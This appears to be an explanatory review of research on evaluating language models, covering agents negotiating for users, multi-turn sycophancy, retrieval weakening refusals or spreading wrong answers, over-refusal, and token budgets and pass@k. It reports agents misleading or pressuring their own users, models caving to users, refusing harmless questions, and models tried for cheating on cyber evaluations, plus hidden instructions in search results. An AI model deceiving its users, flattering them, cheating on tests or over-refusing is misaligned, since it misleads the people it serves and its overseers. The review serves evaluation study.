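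Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models might ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly, but this experiment can't show whether they do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of a newer product, ChatGPT Health, in which the system advised people in more than half of emergencies to seek care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also changed when family or friends played down the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care.

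### How a user's presence affects an agent

An agent may act differently when it can consult the person it represents. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 11,200 negotiations, using eight models and seven games such as selling a bike or dividing money. In half the runs, each agent negotiated alone, with its user's preferences in its prompt. In the other half, one agent could privately consult a simulated user, who had to approve the deal.

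Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. The share of runs in which they made false claims to the other side, applied unsupported pressure or offered terms outside the game also rose, from 2.6% to 5.5%. In 14.3% of runs, agents misled or improperly pressured their own user, for example by falsely claiming that a seller had refused to lower a price.

The 14.3% figure doesn't show that having a user made agents less honest, because agents negotiating alone had no user to mislead. Most of the increase in this behaviour towards the other side came from inaccurate statements about the negotiation, which could be honest mistakes rather than deception. Agents with a user also had to ask for preferences that the other agents could read in their prompts, so the two groups differed in how they got information as well as in whether they had a user.

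Another test used a passive user who only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you." The extra earnings disappeared, but agents still misled or pressured the user in 8.6% of runs. One agent told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system." Longer negotiations explained only about a third of the increase in bad behaviour towards the other side.

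The results varied greatly by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in 50.0% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 16.3% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. GPT-5.6 Terra also behaved slightly better towards the other side when it had a user, so an average across models is a poor guide to any one model.

### Agreement and safeguards in long chats

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In a test of medical conversations with five models, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found sycophancy in 2.53% of single-turn responses and 6.99% of multi-turn responses. The rate rose in every model except GPT-OSS-120B, which stayed below 1% in both settings.

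Current models show the same problem. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that 94% of the sycophancy failures it identified came after the first reply. A test that stopped after one answer would have missed these failures. The figure alone doesn't prove that the risk rises with each turn, because most replies in a long conversation come after the first. A system prompt telling the models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy but also made most of them more likely to withhold support that the user deserved.

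Once a model gives in to a user, its agreement becomes part of the context. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models that had given in often kept agreeing in later turns. Safety tests that keep up pressure over several turns can also produce different scores from single-prompt tests, and sometimes rank models differently.

OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes OpenAI's statement that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks its safety rules.

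OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes updates meant to detect risk that emerges gradually. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. These percentages alone don't show how often the safeguards still fail.

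## How does retrieved text change a model's answers?

A model's answers can depend heavily on whether the text it retrieves is accurate. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), six models answered about 53% of a set of factual questions correctly from memory and 94% with accurate search results. When the researchers edited the results to include a plausible wrong answer, the models repeated it 75% of the time. Retrieved text can also lead a model to answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, mainly when the text is about the harmful topic. This effect varies widely between models and is small in several commercial ones.

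### From question to documents to answer

Retrieval-augmented generation means fetching documents and placing them in the context before the model answers. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's chat assistant for the maximum daily dose of a drug. The hospital has already split its guidelines into short passages. A search program called a retriever ranks the passages by how well they match the question. The software puts the top few into the prompt with the question and an instruction such as "Use only these documents", and the model answers.

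An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the answers without and with documents as

$$r_0=G(i_0\oplus q),\qquad r_k=G(i_k\oplus D_k\oplus q)$$

where *G* is the model, *q* is the question, *D*ₖ is the *k* documents that the retriever ranks highest, and ⊕ joins pieces of text. The instructions *i*₀ and *i*ₖ differ too, because only *i*ₖ mentions documents. Comparing the two answers therefore measures the effect of the documents and the new instruction together.

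Retrieved documents are part of the model's context, like tool descriptions and earlier turns, so a test without them may not predict how the model behaves with them. They can supply facts the model never learned, or lead it into errors it would not otherwise have made. They also change the task from answering a question to summarising sources, and developers have mostly designed safety training for models working without documents.

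Simple retrieval systems use the user's question as the search query. A search agent writes its own queries and can search again after reading the results, so the text it retrieves also depends on the model.

### Harmful requests with and without documents

An and colleagues asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Eight of the models behaved markedly less safely with the paragraphs. The share of questions that Llama-3-8B answered unsafely rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and its unsafe answers spread from 7 of 16 categories of harm to all 16.

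The documents rarely contained a harmful answer. The researchers counted a set of five documents as unsafe if two classifiers agreed that at least one of them was unsafe. By that measure, 94.7% of the sets were safe. The table shows how often some of the models gave unsafe answers.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
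| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents had a larger effect than safe ones, but they were so rare that 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers were given with safe documents. The last two columns also cover different questions, and most of the unsafe documents were about malware, so part of the gap between the columns may come from the topic.

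Even a single retrieved document could noticeably change how often a model gave unsafe answers, although the documents were nearly always harmless. More documents tended to raise the rate further. Sometimes the model used harmless information in harmful ways, such as drawing on a description of how police track vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, it added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

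Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed safe with and without retrieved documents. Gemma-7B looked safe only because it was bad at using the documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it refused 22% of the time and answered 42.5% correctly, the worst result of the 11 models.

A test without documents can also overstate a danger. An and colleagues used automated methods to find prompts that made Llama-3-8B comply with harmful requests when it had no documents. Most of those prompts stopped working once the software added documents.

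*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with agents built on them that could search Wikipedia or the web. Nearly all the agents refused fewer harmful requests and gave more stereotyped and harmful answers than the plain models. In one harm test, GPT-4o-mini refused 75% of requests without retrieval and between 57% and 68% as an agent. Its score on a five-point scale, where higher scores mean fewer stereotypes, fell from 4.28 to between 3.13 and 3.54.

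The researchers also tested copies of the four open models with the refusal mechanism removed. On one bias test, Gemma3-4B refused 96% of prompts, the altered copy refused 75%, and the unaltered model refused only about half when it ran as an agent. Safety instructions restored some of the agents' lost refusals. Retrieval did not significantly change the safety of one model's answers to 250 harmless prompts.

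One document was enough to produce most of the change, as in the work of An and colleagues. An agent that ran four rounds of searches, with up to ten documents each, did only slightly worse than an agent that fetched a single page. Better search queries raised the share of relevant documents found from 16.8% to 49.7% without making the agent less safe.

Both of these 2025 experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced. The four open models in Yu and colleagues' experiment were also small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, although the team saw the same decline in Gemma models with up to 27 billion.

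Search agents may give harmful answers more often than systems that search once. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without search, and up to three times as often after training that rewarded only correct answers. Harmful answers were more common when the agent had written an unsafe query. The queries may not have caused the answers, since a model that searches for how to kidnap someone might also explain it without searching. Training that also rewarded safe queries and safe answers cut a 7-billion-parameter agent's harmful answers by over 90%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

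### Content, length or recall?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these results. The documents may contain the harmful answer. Developers did most of their safety training on short prompts, so it may work less well in a long context. Text about a dangerous topic may lead the model to reproduce what it learned about that topic in training. Or instructions to search and summarise may direct the model towards finishing the task and away from judging the request. Yu and colleagues favour this last explanation, since neither the amount nor the quality of the retrieved text made much difference. However, their agents had new instructions and a new scaffold as well as documents, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

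Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the effect of content from that of length by choosing which documents the models received. They wrote harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and put 346 of them to five open models under four conditions: no documents, a document with the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. The table shows how often each model gave the specific harmful information requested.

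| Model | No documents | Answer in document | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Results were similar when safety classifiers checked the answers for harm rather than correctness. Every model was least safe when a document contained the answer and safest with random documents. With documents on the same topic, three models were about as safe as with no documents, or safer. Phi was slightly less safe, and Qwen clearly less safe.

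If length alone weakened refusals, random documents should have made the models less safe. However, the random documents were not always as long as the others. In one published example, the random documents contained about 8,300 characters, the document with the answer 9,200, and the documents on the same topic 33,900. Even so, the longest context did not produce the most harm.

The low rates with random documents don't show that the models judged the requests better. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told the models to use only the documents, so a model could decline because the answer wasn't there. When asked about a method for causing fatal car accidents, Phi refused on ethical grounds if it had no documents. Given documents about gardening, it replied that they did not mention the subject. A test that counts every refusal as safe would treat these two replies the same.

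These results are hard to reconcile with the finding by An and colleagues that safe documents made Llama-3-8B much less safe. The two experiments used different Llama versions, questions and judges. The definition of a safe document may also matter. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two classifiers agreed that it was, so some of their safe documents may have contained part of an answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept a question only if a checking model found not even a partial answer in the documents on the same topic.

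### When the harmful answer comes from the model

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, looked for the source of the harmful content. They paired 320 harmful requests from HarmBench with 1,405 real web pages, and rated each page on a scale from strongly opposing the requested behaviour to directly helping with it. Eight open models fetched the pages with a tool, and GPT-4o scored their answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

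| What the model read | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Page on an unrelated topic | 1.72 |
| Page opposing the behaviour | 2.25 |
| Page helping with the behaviour | 2.91 |

Pages that warned against the behaviour still raised the average score. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat until it read a page on how fire wardens should respond to one. The model then wrote a detailed threat, although the page had no instructions for writing one.

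To find out where such details came from, the researchers examined 26 cases from Qwen2.5-7B and 28 from Qwen2.5-14B in which an opposing page had made the answer more harmful. GPT-4o scored the pages at about 2 and the answers at more than 4. About 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page. Paraphrasing could explain some of that, so the researchers also compared the answers with what each model wrote from memory with its refusals disabled. The answer's vocabulary was closer to this text than to the page in 79% of cases for the smaller model and 91% for the larger, although these figures come from only 14 and 11 cases.

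The researchers also tested which features of the pages weakened refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of starting the answer with a word typical of a refusal was 83% with no page and 18% with an opposing page. It was 65% when they replaced the opposing page's harmful terms with neutral ones but kept its warnings, and 77% with an unrelated page of the same length. The unrelated-page result is better evidence against the length explanation than the random documents in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, because the lengths matched.

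How the page reached the model mattered less than its topic. The average score was 2.47 when the pages were pasted into the prompt without a tool and 2.66 when the model fetched them, so most of the rise from 1.80 occurred without any tool use. When the model fetched the page before the user made the harmful request, the score was 2.44. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less likely to refuse once it has started acting on a harmful request. That would be a form of the behavioural shift that Yu and colleagues propose, but it accounts for only a small part of the increase.

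The evidence for the recall explanation is strongest in Qwen models. The opposing pages raised the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and 14B by more than 0.9 points, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's by only 0.17 and slightly lowered Gemma-3-12B's. *RAG-Safety-Bench* likewise found that documents without the answer made Qwen-2.5-7B clearly less safe, but not Llama or Gemma. Half of the eight open models in the web experiment were Qwen, so its averages probably overstate the effect for models in general.

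In six mostly commercial models, pages opposing the harmful behaviour also raised the harm score, but often only slightly. The increase was between 0.07 and 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. An operator can't reliably prevent harmful answers by screening documents, because a harmless page may be enough to prompt one. A safety classifier flagged only 39% of the pages that directly helped with the behaviour and 19% of those that opposed it.

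### When the retrieved text is wrong

Retrieval can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Yang and colleagues gave 14 models 418 factual questions and a web search tool, then edited the search results. For example, when the question asked for the current German chancellor, the edited results named Olaf Scholz, a former one. The models repeated this kind of plausible error in 68.0% of the runs in which they saw it. They repeated invented or implausible answers 36.9% of the time, and answers to unrelated questions, such as "11" as the chancellor's name, 12.6%.

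Relying on a search tool rather than memory is often sensible, especially for facts that change. Yang and colleagues therefore separately analyzed questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. On these questions, the models switched to the plausible wrong answer 56.4% of the time, with rates ranging from 21% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 76% for GPT-5.4-nano. The rate was above 50% even for facts that never change. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without the tool, but several named Albert II, a monkey, when given edited search results. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 abandoned correct answers in 33% to 40% of cases.

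These figures don't show that the models would do better to ignore search results. For the six models that averaged 53% from memory and 94% with accurate results, let *w* be the share of questions for which the results are wrong. Even if wrong results always led to a wrong answer, searching would be more accurate overall as long as

$$0.94\,(1-w)>0.53,\qquad w<0.44$$

A model that relies on its search results can be right more often overall and still get many questions wrong that it would have answered correctly on its own. A test without search would miss both effects.

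Across the search test and a similar test with a code-running tool, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated an error warned the user about a conflict. But a large Qwen model mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 59% of the search runs where it adopted the wrong answer, and mentioned the correct answer in 28.5%.

Telling six of the models to check conflicting results with further searches lowered the rate at which they adopted wrong answers from 75% to 70%, without reducing their accuracy when the results were correct. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge lowered the rate to 68%, but their accuracy with correct results fell from 94% to 91%.

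The six models adopted the wrong answer 75% of the time when it came from the search tool, 77% when the user supplied it and 83% when it appeared as a document in the prompt, so a single-prompt test with a misleading document would have predicted the search agents' behaviour fairly well. Such a test would not have predicted how the models responded to the code-running tool. They accepted its wrong results 40% of the time, but accepted the same numbers only 2% to 4% of the time when they appeared in the prompt.

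Unreliable results from the open web can lead models to produce unsafe output. A different paper titled *SafeSearch*, by Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), tested 17 models in three search scaffolds with 300 cases of unreliable results, including misinformation and hidden instructions. In the worst combination of model and scaffold, GPT-4.1-mini produced the unsafe output in 90.5% of cases. Reminding the models to be careful gave limited protection.

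### Refusing harmless questions

Documents can also make a model refuse a question it should answer. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, combined harmless questions with sets of three, five or seven passages, some of them harmful. One question was about how doctors evaluate chest pain, and its passages included a fake medical certificate for euthanasia. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama rarely refused when all the passages were harmless, and refused more often as the number of harmful ones grew.

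Few real document collections contain this much harmful text, so 53.4% is a poor estimate of how often Llama would refuse in ordinary use. The figure may also include replies that weren't safety refusals. Maskey and colleagues told the models to use only the passages, and some sets contained only harmful ones. A model that correctly replied that the passages didn't answer the question might have been counted as refusing.

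Sometimes a refusal comes from software around the model. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a guessing game in which models received up to 1,024 short Wikipedia texts. The company that runs GLM-5.3 rejected every prompt of that size as potentially unsafe, and the company that runs Kimi K3 rejected seven of eight. The error messages did not identify the offending text, and finding the passages that triggered Kimi's filter took 105 requests. Smaller prompts got through, so a test with only a few documents would have missed the problem.

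## How much does the token budget change a capability score?

How much a larger token budget raises a model's score depends on the benchmark. In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published tests of up to 12 models with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens. Going beyond the usual budget raised scores by about 12 percentage points on hard mathematics problems and expert exam questions, but by 0.3 points on questions about health. Some of the gains came from letting a model submit several answers and counting the best one, which someone using the model often couldn't do.

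### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator can use a token budget serially or in parallel. Serial compute goes into one long attempt, in which the model can explore, test its work and fix mistakes. Parallel compute is split across separate attempts at the same task, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. A budget of ten million tokens could allow one run of that length or ten runs of a million tokens each.

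The usual measure for parallel attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For independent attempts that each have a chance *p* of success, it has the same formula as the chance of at least one violation in a long run:

$$\mathrm{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad 1-0.95^{50}\approx 92\%$$

A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each try will solve it at least once in 50 tries about 92% of the time. A test that takes one sample would usually record the same task as a failure.

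The formula applies to a single task. Applying it to a benchmark's average score would overstate the benchmark's pass@k, because successes cluster on some tasks, as in ShellBench. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore applies the formula to each task, using that task's own *p*, and defines the benchmark's pass@k as the average of the results. It also recommends reporting pass@k for several values of *k*, because further training can raise a model's score with one attempt while lowering its score with 256.

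Evaluators don't know *p* and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a result that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) pointed out. Its alternative is to make *n* attempts, count the *c* successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contain at least one success:

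$$\widehat{\mathrm{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, half of the possible groups of five attempts include that success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Treating the observed 10% success rate as the true rate would give 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

A large gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows that a model can find solutions but does not do so consistently. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against drawing any further conclusion from the gap, since pass@k neither predicts nor limits how well the model would do after more training.

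### Finding the right answer among many

With a 5% success rate, 50 tries produce two or three right answers on average and more than 45 wrong ones. The 92% chance of getting at least one right answer is useful in practice only if a person or program can tell which answers are right. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, from precision, how often a correct attempt can be picked out.

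When tests can check the answers, the score that matters is coverage, the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves. Brown and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct as an agent on SWE-bench Lite, where it solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts per task. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. But the benchmark's own tests identified the working patches, and a programmer with a newly reported bug may not have a test for it yet.

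Extra attempts raised the final score much less on mathematics problems without an automatic checker. On a sample from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. But when the researchers chose one answer per problem by majority vote, by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), or by a combination of the two, the biggest improvement was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote cannot select a correct answer that appears only a few times in 10,000, and the reward model did little better.

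Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier, school-level problems and found it valid in more than 90% of cases. This suggests that the rare correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses, and that a better checker could have used the reasoning to help identify them.

Newer methods are better at choosing among attempts but still miss many of the successful ones. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one attempt from each of three models at every task in SWE-bench Verified. The models averaged 76.1%, and at least one of the three solved 84.4% of the tasks. When another model scored the attempts and picked one for each task, the selected attempts solved 78.2%, about a quarter of the possible improvement over the average.

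*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to pick a passing run from five recorded runs on each of 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five runs had passed on 50 tasks and none had on three, so the choice mattered only for the other 36. A model that scored the transcripts chose a passing run on 24 of them. The paper's own system used the same model but recreated the files each run had left behind, worked out what the task required and ran checks. It succeeded on 30. That count may be slightly high, because the system got credit if a passing run was among several tied for first place.

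### Going beyond the usual budget

In the June 2026 study, which found that published results often omit the token budget, AISI's researchers ran three Claude Opus models and three GPT-5 models on five benchmarks. They also reused earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, a set of 71 short hacking challenges and a simulated attack on a company's network. The newest models run on the five main benchmarks were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which developers have since replaced with stronger ones.

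The researchers raised the token budget to 5 million tokens for Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million for SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million for the other three main benchmarks. They allowed 50 and 100 million for the cyber tests. They also used context compaction, which shortens the record of a long run so that the model can keep working after its context would have filled up. AISI's *Compaction*, a guide to its testing software, lists several ways to do this, including having a model summarise the earlier messages.

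The third change let a model submit an answer, then refine it or try something else. In one condition, the model got the same acknowledgement whether it was right or wrong. In the other, it learned whether each answer was correct, and the run ended after a correct one. Both conditions scored each run by its best submission.

To show how scores rose with the budget, let *s*ᵢ be the best score in run *i*, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The curve for *N* runs at a budget of *t* tokens is

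$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t)$$

where the last term is 1 if the run had reached its best score by *t* and 0 otherwise. Suppose three of four runs find a correct answer, after 200,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens. The score is 25% at a budget of 1 million, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million. The curve can never fall, even if a model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

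The table gives the average gain in percentage points between the usual budget and the largest one tested.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
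| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

These gains are hard to compare directly because the researchers increased some budgets far more than others. The TerminalBench budget rose by only about 37%, while the HealthBench budget rose roughly 600-fold. By a rough calculation, TerminalBench scores rose at a rate of about 9 points per tenfold increase in tokens, compared with about 12 on FrontierMath, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when the budget ran out, so the small gain there doesn't show that they had reached their limit.

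The FrontierMath figure is based on 12 public problems, so each is worth more than 8 points, and some may have been in the newer models' training data. The study used 100 tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. The gains also varied widely between models, and on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam the spread was nearly as large as the average gain.

The models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam. The usual test accepts only one answer, so some of the 11.9 points must come from extra answers rather than longer reasoning. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions so that a model could not work through the options.

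### Two sets of figures for software tasks

AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* seems to contradict the small software gains in the study. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro.

The difference comes mainly from the starting point. Published tests of these benchmarks usually limit time or the number of turns, so the researchers used their own runs to estimate how many tokens those limits allow. The estimates ranged from 932,000 to 7.3 million for TerminalBench and from 473,000 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The study measures gains from the top of each range, whereas the post starts near the bottom, so the study's figures leave out the large rise in scores between 1 million and several million tokens.

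Doubling an already generous limit does little to raise a coding agent's score on SWE-Bench Pro. But a test that stops the agent after 50 turns, as some published tests do, could considerably underestimate its ability.

### Tasks that take tens of millions of tokens

Some successes appear only with budgets far larger than most evaluators use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes experiments, run with the security company Irregular, in which models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, so a low token cap can also distort estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete.

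In the March experiments, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Most of the expense comes from repeating many tasks several times.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, twenty runs at $10 each with four successes would cost $50 per success. As the token budget grows, the cost per success should fall at first because more runs succeed, then rise when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone who wants affordable results. It may be too low for an evaluator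 who wants to know the most a model can do, since the hardest tasks may need more tokens.

AISI had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely. Some late solves may also be false, because every model AISI tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat.

### Submitting more than once

In the June study, allowing more than one submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The next table shows the gain in percentage points from the first submission to the best, and how many submissions it took to reach 90% of that gain. These gains partly overlap with those from larger token budgets, since each new submission uses tokens.

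| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions without feedback | Submissions with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 | 13 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 | 5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 | 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 | 3 |

Feedback clearly made eventual success more likely on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the other three benchmarks, the difference could be due to chance.

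This kind of feedback helped most on the exam, where real users are least likely to have it. Programmers can often get it by running tests, but people who ask a model expert questions usually can't. Someone who already knew which answers were wrong might not need the model.

Even the gains without feedback overstate the models' performance, because the scorer still picked the best submission. When the researchers instead counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct patch generally kept it. In a small pilot, having a model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

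In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026), Lyu, Huang and colleagues compared feedback with other kinds of help. They gave six models one chance to repair each of 194 failed attempts at short programming problems. Before the repair, a model could get up to 2,048 extra tokens for planning, a specification of what the code should do, or the results of running public tests. The researchers tried every combination and measured the share of hidden tests that the repaired code passed.

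The specification raised that share by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, while the test results raised it by at most 3. The gain from extra planning fell from 13.1 points to 0.7 as the models became more capable. Yet three of the four leading models, when allowed one kind of help, chose test results in 95% to 100% of cases and gained less than they would have from a random choice.

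Capable models may still benefit from a larger budget. The planning step was tiny compared with AISI's budgets, and the model couldn't run code or gather new information while planning. The failed attempts also came from a small model, so the stronger models may have been able to repair many of them without help.

### Why HealthBench stops improving

For each HealthBench question, doctors wrote a list of criteria that add or subtract points. The June study used a set of harder questions and gave the six models no tools. All of them stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

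A higher token limit could hardly have changed the HealthBench scores, because almost no run reached the limit. The software stopped a run when a model made at least three consecutive submissions with the same meaning, and every HealthBench run without feedback ended this way. On TerminalBench, however, 34.5% of the runs without feedback used their whole token budget.

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing. A model answering a health question without tools can't run a test to find out what to change. But the study doesn't rule out other explanations. The models may lack the medical knowledge, the grader may fail to reward better answers, or a different scaffold might make better use of the tokens.

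Resubmission raised HealthBench results by about 14 points on average and a larger budget added only 0.3, but the two figures use different scales. The budget figure is the change in the average score, while the resubmission figure is the change in the share of runs whose best score passed a threshold of 0.38. A small improvement can move an answer past that threshold. The extra submissions must also have been short, since nearly all the improvement came within the first 16,000 tokens.

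Grading errors may account for some of the resubmission gain. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and when two stronger models roughly agreed on a score, its score typically differed from theirs by about 0.24. It was too generous about as often as it was too harsh, and the researchers argue that such errors cancel out. They do in an average of all scores, but when only the best of several scores counts, scores that are too high by chance are more likely to be kept.

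### Splitting the same budget

The June study also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that split the same total budget. The figures are averages across models at the largest budget tested.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 |
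| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 |

Splitting the token budget across several runs helps only if each run still has enough tokens to finish. If a task takes at least 2 million tokens, splitting a budget of 10 million into ten runs leaves each run too short to solve it. Ten runs began to outscore a single run with the same total budget at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, and somewhere between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

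Newer models generally gained less from being restarted. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although 12 problems are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The results for ten runs are pass@10 scores, so they again assume that something can recognise a success. The two largest gains are on the benchmarks where a user would find it hardest to tell which run succeeded. Grading errors explain very little of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. When the researchers checked the grader against two stronger models, it had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. HealthBench grades were much noisier, and taking the best of ten runs would again favour answers that happened to be marked too high.

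### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher at a given budget by solving tasks that older models could not, solving the same tasks more often, or using fewer tokens to solve them. The June study calls these reach, reliability and efficiency.

Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run needs. Two models could both succeed in half of all runs, one by always solving the same half of the tasks and the other by solving every task half the time. With enough attempts at each task, the second would score close to 100%, while the first would stay at 50%.

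Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance of solving a task of average difficulty at least twice rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 on the short cyber challenges, but by only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

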